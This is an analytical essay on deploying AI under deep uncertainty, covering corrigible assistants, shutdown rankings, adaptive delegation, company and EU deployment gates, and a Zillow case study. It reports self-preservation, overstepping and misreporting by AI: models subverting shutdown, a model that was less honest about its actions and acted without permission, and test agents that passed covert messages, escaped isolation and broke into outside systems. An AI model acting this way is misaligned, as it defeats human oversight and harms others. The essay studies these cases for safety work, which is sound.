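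In this example, the AI stops asking once it is more than 80% confident. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for it to defer to a fallible person. An AI that is 95% confident is still slightly uncertain, but it will act without asking her, even when it is wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. An AI that kept only its best guess about those preferences never deferred. Rough methods of tracking uncertainty led to decisions fairly close to those of the most accurate method, so an AI may benefit from estimating its own uncertainty even if the estimates are imperfect.

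### Incomplete preferences

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are incomplete if she cannot rank some pairs. For example, an official placing a refugee family might compare a city that scores 80 for jobs and 40 for schools with one that scores 60 for jobs and 70 for schools. If she has no fixed view of how many points for jobs are worth a point for schools, she may be unable to rank the cities. This differs from thinking them equally good, because she would still be unable to rank them if the first city scored one more point for jobs.

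Software that collects people's preferences usually forces them to choose. On Monday the official might give jobs and schools equal weight and pick the second city by 65 points to 60. On Tuesday she might give jobs a weight of 70% and pick the first city by 68 to 63. She hasn't misjudged either city, but an AI that assumes she uses a single scale will conclude that she makes mistakes. If it is also certain about what she wants, it will stop deferring to her.

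Benavoli and colleagues solve this by letting her answer that she can't rank the options. The AI can then learn separate scales for jobs and schools. They prove that if she makes no mistakes on either scale, deferring to her is again never worse than the alternatives. They consider the common practice of training language models on forced choices between two answers "flawed from the start".

This is a good argument for recording disagreement about values, the third part of RAND's definition of deep uncertainty, instead of averaging it away. It is weaker as a proof that safety requires incomplete preferences, because an AI that learned from forced choices but remained uncertain might still defer in many cases. A drawback of the second scale is that the AI will often be unable to decide. This matters more for a reservoir operator, who has to act before the storm arrives, than for an official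 who can take another week to place a family.

### Obeying a shutdown command

Deferring is no use if the AI prevents people from switching it off. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

Developers could reward an AI for obeying a shutdown instruction, but the reward would have to outweigh everything the AI could achieve by continuing. If obeying earns 100 points and each remaining task earns 30, the AI will stop when it has three tasks left but not when it has four. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a lexicographic ranking, in which the AI first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. It will then obey no matter how many tasks remain.

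*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety values above the agent's ordinary goal. Once the agent has satisfied those values, it maximizes that goal, so a badly chosen goal can still cause harm that the values do not cover.

The shutdown proof uses complete preferences, so the strict ranking solves the problem without needing incomplete ones. Strict rankings work badly for vaguer rules. A self-driving car that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might never drive, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone. A shutdown command is much clearer, but people still have to make switching off safe. For example, an aircraft's autopilot needs a pilot who can take over.

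These theorems describe an ideal AI that already has the right kind of preferences. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build a lexicographic ranking into a real system. If an AI learns the ranking from examples that leave out whether people had asked it to stop, and in most of them people wanted it to keep running, it will learn to prefer staying on. The theorems also do not cover an AI that accepts a worse outcome now to gain control of its off switch later.

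The guarantees for assistance can also fail when the person and the AI share a goal but hold different beliefs. An engineer and an AI may both aim to keep a town dry but disagree about whether the storm will hit it. Such disagreement is normal under deep uncertainty, so the guarantees are least reliable on the tasks where people would most want the AI to ask them.

### Shifting authority between AI and people

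*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, by Matthew Dixon, leaves the AI as it is and changes how much weight an organisation gives its advice. The final decision is

α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

where the reference comes from a process that the organisation has already validated. If the AI would put 80% of a fund into shares, the reference would put in 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 50%.

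The organisation cannot see which state, or regime, the market is in. It gives each regime on a list a probability and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. It also tracks how reliable the AI has been and calculates a warning measure:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, D how sharply they have just changed, and C the expected loss. The organisation then chooses α to maximize its expected long-run result minus several penalties. One penalty is proportional to α times Belief-at-Risk, so the AI tends to lose authority when Belief-at-Risk rises. The others are for financial risk, departing from the reference and the cost of human intervention.

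Belief-at-Risk can be low even when the organisation is nearly certain of a loss, because H is close to zero when the organisation is nearly sure of anything. Suppose the organisation would lose 10 points in a crash and nothing in a calm market. If the probability of a crash has been steady at 10%, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.5, and if that probability then jumps to 40%, it rises to about 5.1. But at a steady 99% it is only 0.8. The measure is also close to zero if the organisation is wrongly sure that the market is calm.

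Dixon tested the rule on simulated markets, with 500 runs for each quality of AI. The table shows average annual growth.

| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Shared authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Sharing authority reduced the average largest fall in the fund's value from 34.8% to 12.5% when the AI was fragile, but lowered annual growth by 2.8 percentage points when the AI was perfect.

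In another set of simulations, Dixon compared the rule with five simpler ones, and it scored best in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where the AI was always poor, a rule that simply pulled decisions back towards the reference did slightly better. But the comparison favours Dixon's rule, because the score penalizes much the same things the rule is designed to avoid. On investment performance, Dixon's rule only tied with one that relied on the AI when the AI reported high confidence.

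A replay of historical market data was less encouraging. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the AI's share of authority rose from 26% to 76%, but the fund's Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its volatility) fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was not trying to find a profitable strategy, but an organisation would want to understand this result before adopting the rule.

The simulations involved only ordinary risk, because the organisation had a complete list of regimes and the probabilities of moving between them. Even so, the regime it judged most likely was the true one only 54.6% of the time. Like the seawall planner who considered only two emissions scenarios, it would mistake an unlisted regime for one it knows. A tester could check how serious this is by adding unlisted regimes, then using scenario discovery to find when the organisation gives the AI too much authority.

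The reference process still offers some protection against surprises, because the organisation can reduce the AI's authority if its record gets worse, even without knowing why. This requires quick results, which a fund has and a housing ministry usually lacks. It also requires decisions that people can sensibly blend, such as how to divide a fund between shares and bonds. Blending fails when a ship must choose between two safe routes around a rock, because steering halfway between them would hit the rock.

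### Comparison with robust satisficing

| Approach | What people must supply | What it helps prevent | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration-based agent | An acceptable range and a correct model | Pushing a measure to an extreme | A wrong measure or model |
| Assistant that defers | A competent person with time to answer | Acting against her wishes | An AI that is confidently wrong |
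| Adaptive delegation | A list of regimes, their probabilities and a validated reference | Relying on an AI as it gets worse | A regime missing from the list |
| Info-gap robust satisficing | A requirement, a best estimate and a family of possible errors | Choosing a plan that a small error would ruin | A kind of error that nobody listed |

Info-gap robust satisficing is the method closest to the aspiration-based agent, because both need someone to define an acceptable result. The agent relies on its model to keep the average result acceptable, whereas a robust satisficer tries to find out how wrong the model could be. The voting argument for robust satisficing is about plans that remain acceptable under many different assumptions, so it gives the agent little support.

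Redesign can make AI usable on some tasks where an organisation would have to rule out a plain maximizer. An assistant that asks before acting may be fine for placing refugees, where an official has time to answer. But each design depends on the task having certain features, such as an accurate model, quick results or a person who can take over. In a nuclear crisis, where all of these may be missing, a redesigned system could fail for much the same reasons as the original.

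An AI that searches for the most robust plan also faces the problems of optimization. Suppose it compares 1,000 hospital schedules, each of which can actually tolerate operations overrunning by ten minutes. The errors in its estimates of this tolerance are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two minutes. Because the AI picks the schedule with the highest estimate, its choice will appear to tolerate about 16 minutes, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. If the hospital needs a tolerance of 12 minutes, the AI will accept a schedule that is not good enough.

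Stopping at the first schedule that appears to tolerate 12 minutes would reduce the average overestimate from about six minutes to three. But the hospital would still get a schedule that tolerates only ten minutes, and it would need a new measurement to discover this.

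## Deployment gates: current rules and what these methods would change

AI companies and governments already have rules for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Most of these rules sort systems by the model's capabilities or the intended area of use. Methods for deep uncertainty would instead sort systems by the conditions under which they fail when their assumptions are wrong.

### OpenAI's reviews

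The newest company rules are in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. They divide a model's life into the stages of research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

A longer account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains why each stage relies on different safeguards. During research, OpenAI depends on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. Isolation no longer gives much protection once employees use the model with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves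 as intended and whether monitors would notice if it did not. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before public release.

More capable models require stricter safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. Neither rating rules out release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, which is now public, as Critical for cybersecurity.

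OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, contains two ideas similar to methods for deep uncertainty. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also records why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Scenario discovery can identify such conditions, including ones that nobody foresaw.

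OpenAI would like to base its decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an aspiration, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability and makes it hard to match the rigor of those industries.

The reviews have already stopped one model. In September, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about what it had done, and would push ahead without asking permission. The deciding evidence was therefore about behaviour, and OpenAI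 compared the new model with the one people were already using.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

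As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

The gate again applies to models according to their capability and opens according to the state of the safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar law, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capability.

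A pause like this is simple to apply, but it does not distinguish between tasks. The same model might be fine for planning parcel deliveries and unfit to advise a government in a crisis, yet ordinary customers cannot use it for either. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether the standard has been met, since the company decides that.

### The EU AI Act's lists

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by use. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned practices such as social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

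Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, border control, ambulance dispatch and safety components in water and electricity supply. A provider may sell a system for these uses if the provider manages the risks throughout the system's life, tests it, keeps records, and lets people oversee and stop it. A system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if, for example, it does only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people.

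Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, so the bans are the more settled part of this gate.

Sorting by use is closer to what the earlier cases suggest, because it starts from the system's job. But the lists depend more on how much harm a use could cause than on how uncertain the task is. The table compares the current gates with what mattered in three of those cases.

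| System | Company gates | EU AI Act | What mattered most in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seawall planner for a city | Do not apply, because it is a small specialised system | Flood defence is not on the list | Planners can measure the sea and raise the wall in time |
| Language model advising in a nuclear crisis | Apply to the model, whatever the task | Exempts purely military systems | Deadlines, opponents and irreversible harm |
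| Language model advising on housing policy | Apply to the model, whatever the task | General policy advice is not on the list | Slow results and disputed goals |

None of the gates sorts systems primarily by how they fail when their assumptions are wrong. OpenAI's written justifications come closest, and the Act's risk management rules also require providers to consider foreseeable risks.

### Plans for when a gate fails

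Two papers from 2026 apply methods for deep uncertainty to AI governance, although both concentrate on what happens after prevention fails.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies have fairly clear rules for stopping a dangerous release but few plans for responding together if one causes harm. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model copies itself off its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. The developer, a cloud company and a government agency might all need to act, possibly without having discussed how beforehand.

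Borrowing from RDM, Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Those that failed to act as promised might lose a bond.

Part of the case for this comes from experiments with climate change games, in which players can prevent a catastrophe if enough of them pay. When the players don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it and understand the stakes. Each expects the others not to pay enough. Plans filed in advance might help because each organisation could see what the others intended, even if they disagreed about the risk.

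The paper also explains why companies are unlikely to do this unprompted. A company that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also prefer vague triggers, because precise ones leave them less room to negotiate. The registry is still a proposal, and a company could file an impressive plan it couldn't carry out.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government needs to be able to do in an AI crisis. They criticise plans built around the most likely threat. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

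The method begins with four threats: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, the planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended. They then write a scenario for each of the eight combinations.

Raters then assess each government capability, such as the ability to contain a deployed model, in every scenario. They first decide whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects.

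In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If the same held in a full study, a government could start preparing before deciding how cautious to be. One rule, which counted only measures that could stop the crisis by themselves, gave a very different ranking. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%.

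The pilot is too small to guide spending, since at most two people rated each capability. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the results as tentative. Counting scenarios has the same weakness as counting futures in RDM, especially because the researchers chose the more severe scenario when several fitted a combination.

Both papers take the use of many futures and signposts from RDM, but they rely on expert judgment for the rest and don't run their plans through a simulator.

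### A gate for one task

An organisation can use the same methods earlier, when it is deciding whether to give an AI system a particular task. For example, a city considering software to choose which ambulance goes to each emergency could work through seven steps.

1. State the unacceptable outcome. The city might decide that no more than 5% of critical patients may wait over 15 minutes. It should do so before anyone sees the test results. If people cannot agree on the standard, they should settle that first, because the software has no agreed goal to pursue.

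2. List the disputed assumptions. Ambulance crews, hospitals and residents write down what could be wrong with the software's objective, its model of the city, its probabilities and the range of its training data. They make their lists before seeing the developer's.

3. Include the existing human procedure as an option. The dispatchers face the same simulated emergencies as the software. A version in which they work together is a third option.

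4. Test every option across many futures. The futures should combine the disputed assumptions, and the developer should not see all of them beforehand.

5. Describe the failing conditions. Suppose the software does badly when a heatwave coincides with a failure of the phone network. The analysts report the coverage and density of this description, measured on new futures.

6. Check whether people can detect those conditions in time. Handing over to the dispatchers works only if

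   time to notice + time to decide + time to hand over < time until serious harm

7. Choose to deploy, limit or withhold the software, and set signposts for reviewing the choice. A refusal needs signposts as much as an approval does, because the software or the city may change.

OpenAI learned a practical lesson about step 6 this year. On 20 September, its monitors noticed within 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. A person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't include the time taken to decide to give the order. An ambulance service would therefore also need to shorten the time taken to detect a problem, check it and decide to stop the system.

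The final choice depends mainly on how the software compares with the dispatchers in the futures where it fails.

| Does the software miss the standard in a plausible future? | Do dispatchers do better there? | Can people notice in time? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Does not matter | Does not matter | Deploy |
| Yes | No | Does not matter | Deploy if it does better elsewhere, and look for a third option |
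| Yes | Yes | Yes | Limit, with dispatchers taking over in those conditions |
| Yes | Yes | No | Withhold, unless the parties agree that those futures are unlikely enough to accept |

The last row still leaves room for judgment. If the harm is reversible and very unlikely, the city may reasonably accept it. If an info-gap analyst and an RDM analyst disagree about the choice, they should first check whether they are using the same requirement.

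Steps 2, 4 and 5 and the signposts in step 7 come from RDM. Step 1 is common to both methods, and step 3 follows Ben-Haim's comparison of an innovation with the familiar option. The time test in step 6, the table of choices and the use of all seven steps as a deployment gate are a synthesis. No source proposes the whole sequence, and nobody has tested it.

Doing all this for every use of AI would be too expensive. Expert ratings of tasks could help an organisation choose which ones need a full test.

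### Zillow's home-buying program

In 2018, the American property website Zillow started a program called Zillow Offers, which bought homes to renovate and resell. It based its offers partly on software that estimated what a home would be worth. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the program and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its third-quarter results that year included a $304 million write-down because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

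Software that estimates a price is not an optimizing AI, but the program as a whole was closer to one because it chose offers to meet profit and growth targets. Companies' current deployment gates would not have applied to it, and the AI Act does not list pricing homes as a high-risk use.

The first step would have been easy. Zillow told shareholders that it aimed to break even on the homes it sold, within about two percentage points, so a loss of more than 2% can serve as the unacceptable outcome.

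A reviewer in early 2021 could have listed at least three doubtful assumptions, including that errors in the estimates would cancel out. Zillow's published figures showed that half of its online estimates for homes not on the market were wrong by more than about 7%. If each home's error were independent, with a standard deviation of 10%, the average error over 9,680 homes would be about 0.1%. But if the whole market grew more slowly than forecast, every estimate would be too high, and buying more homes would not reduce the average error.

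Another assumption was that homeowners knew little that the software did not. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and the software values one at $279,000 and the other at $321,000. The first owner refuses the offer and the second accepts. The two estimates are right on average, but Zillow overpays by 7% for the only home it buys. This problem resembles the optimizer's curse, though inspections and fees can reduce the loss.

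In *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that companies like Zillow concentrated on homes that were easy to value and quick to sell. They argued that fast automated offers miss features of a home that are hard to measure, so owners of worse homes can take advantage of the company.

The third assumption was that Zillow could renovate and resell the homes on schedule. The next table shows the combined effect of delays and errors in the price forecast. It assumes that Zillow breaks even if everything goes to plan and that each month of delay costs 1% of the price (invented figures).

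| Resale price compared with forecast | Result if sold on time | Result if sold three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 4% higher | +4% | +1% |
| As forecast | 0% | −3% |
| 4% lower | −4% | −7% |

The program misses its standard in three of the six futures. The familiar option was Zillow's existing business of selling advertising to estate agents, which did not require owning homes.

Zillow could see house prices change from month to month, but it had to forecast them three to six months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes, or about 3,200 a month, and sold 3,032. If it needed two months to notice that its offers were too high and another month to complete purchases it had already agreed to, it would have bought nearly 10,000 homes at the wrong price. At 500 purchases a month, it would have bought 1,500 in the same three months.

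The gate would therefore have favoured a limited program. For example, a company that can bear a loss of $50 million, fears a shared error of 7% and pays $350,000 per home should own no more than about 2,000 homes at once. It could start with homes that are easy to value and grow only while its forecasts stay accurate.

A signpost based on forecast accuracy might have given a warning before the losses appeared. Zillow earned nearly 6% on the homes it sold in the second quarter of 2021, far outside its target range, because prices had risen faster than it expected. That profit showed that the forecasts could miss by much more than the program could tolerate, though few managers would treat an unexpected profit as a warning. By November, Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on homes sold in the fourth quarter.

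### What Zillow's losses can prove

People still dispute how much the algorithm was to blame. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company anticipated. Two weeks earlier, Zillow had said it was pausing new purchases because of a backlog in renovations. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had raised offers above the software's figures to buy more homes.

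The investment bank KeyBanc examined 650 of Zillow's homes around the time of the closure and found that the company had listed about two thirds for less than it paid. This supports the claim that Zillow overpaid, but does not show whether software or managers caused it. A task-level gate can cover both, because it tests the program as people will run it. If managers can override the software, the tests should include futures where they do so to meet a sales target.

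Zillow's rival Opendoor used a similar approach and stayed in business. A gate strict enough to stop Zillow might have stopped Opendoor too. But Opendoor lost more than $900 million in the third quarter of 2022, after the housing market turned, so its survival in 2021 does not prove that its approach was safe.

Hindsight may make the gate look better than it is. Anyone applying it now knows to look at price forecasts, renovation delays and the pace of buying. A reviewer in 2020 might have focused on the pandemic, interest rates or fraud. She might also have stopped the program before a period when it made money.

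Researchers also cannot estimate from one failed program how often the gate would give false alarms. A fairer test would give reviewers documents from perhaps 40 past programs, some successful and some not, using only those available before the results were known. Researchers could then measure the coverage and density of the reviewers' warnings. The reviewers should not be able to recognise the companies, which would be difficult to ensure with one as famous as Zillow.

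### The cost of waiting

A gate can do harm by blocking a useful system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure existed. Delaying a medical AI could lead to similar deaths, among patients nobody will be able to identify. Safety work also uses resources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the additional computing for OpenAI's safeguards during development at 20%.

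Comparing the system with the existing procedure is the best protection against this error. Suppose the ambulance software would save 20 more lives than the dispatchers in an ordinary year but cost 80 more in a year when it fails. If p is the chance of a bad year, the software saves more lives on average when

20(1 − p) > 80p

which means when p is below 20%. If the dispatchers could take over in time to prevent half of the extra deaths, the limit would rise to about 33%. Withholding the software because it sometimes fails would be a mistake if everyone agreed that p was around 5%.

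When experts put p anywhere from 5% to 50%, the calculation cannot determine whether the city should deploy the software. The city could start with a small district or let the software advise the dispatchers, which would save some lives while people learned more. It should also publish its estimate of the lives lost by waiting. Otherwise officials have a strong incentive to refuse deployment, because people will blame them for a death the software causes but seldom for one it might have prevented.

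### Choosing the futures

Whoever chooses the test futures can bias the result, so a developer could make almost any system look safe and an opponent could make it look unsafe. Planners can also choose a lopsided set without meaning to. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 scenarios used in American national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

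Covering every combination of features chosen in advance, as in their pilot, helps prevent this. For the ambulances, the features might be heavy or normal demand, working or broken phones, and open or closed roads. The city can then report results for each of the eight combinations. Padding the test with quiet days, like the drizzle in the reservoir example, would change the results for only one of them.

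A developer could still manipulate the choice of features, for instance by leaving out staff shortages. Letting critics add features would help, as would the independent panel with changing members that Mengesha proposes for the registry. But critics could keep adding unlikely disasters until no system passed. Someone therefore has to decide which futures are plausible, and should give reasons that others can challenge.

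In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that contested judgments about blocking models are unavoidable because risk assessment is in such a poor state. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he does not trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. A gate that describes the conditions under which a deployment would fail will still require judgment, but it can show people which assumptions they disagree about.

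### Failures that nobody listed

The hardest objection is that a dangerous failure may be missing from every future the analysis considers. During OpenAI's July security test, agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for managing software components. They reached the internet through the same service, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reviewer could easily have listed "the model escapes" without thinking of that route.

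Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Safety devices cannot prevent them all, because nobody can foresee every way failures can combine. Jackson expects such accidents to become normal as organisations connect AI agents to already complex systems.

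Some protections work even when nobody has correctly guessed the cause of a failure. A limit of 2,000 homes would have reduced Zillow's losses whether the fault lay with the forecasts, the managers or the builders. A city that runs its ambulance software in only one district limits the harm from any failure confined to that district. Government planners can also prepare to shut down a model without knowing how it will escape.

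These protections work only when people can limit or stop the harm. They don't help with a single decision that has irreversible effects, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon. For such a task, passing every test is weak evidence that the system is safe, and a plausible chance of a catastrophe that no one has listed is a good reason to withhold it.

### If rivals deploy anyway

A company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Lotz reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the cost is not always obvious in advance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

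One company's delay may also do little for the rest of the world. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Keeping the 14-day waiting period in place throughout rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland therefore wants limits on the computing power used for AI research and an international agreement to slow down.

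These objections apply to using gates to control the pace of AI in general. A gate for a single task can be worthwhile even if no one else adopts it. A hospital that rejects unsafe scheduling software protects its own patients even if other hospitals use that software.

A careful company may also catch up. Jackson argues that countries and firms should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of accidents. Suppose one firm adopts AI at once and gains $10 million a year but loses $3 million a year to accidents. A rival spends two years preparing, then gains the same amount each year and loses only $1 million. The rival's total benefit overtakes the first firm's after nine years. But the first firm could drive the rival out of business before then, so the argument is stronger for countries and large companies than for small ones.

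Competition can also push people to relax a gate when they most need it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This clause accounts for competitive pressure, but it lets the least careful developer influence the standard for everyone. Several companies could instead file plans in advance that commit each to keep a safeguard as long as the others do, provided that somebody can check whether they comply.

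In war, a rival's use of AI is a serious reason to reconsider a decision not to deploy, since a slow defence may lose to a fast attack. The analysts can add futures in which the rival uses AI and compare the options again. Sometimes deploying will be better. But if both sides' AI advisers tend to escalate when time is short, adding the second one could make nuclear war more likely, and the country would be safer keeping its human procedure.
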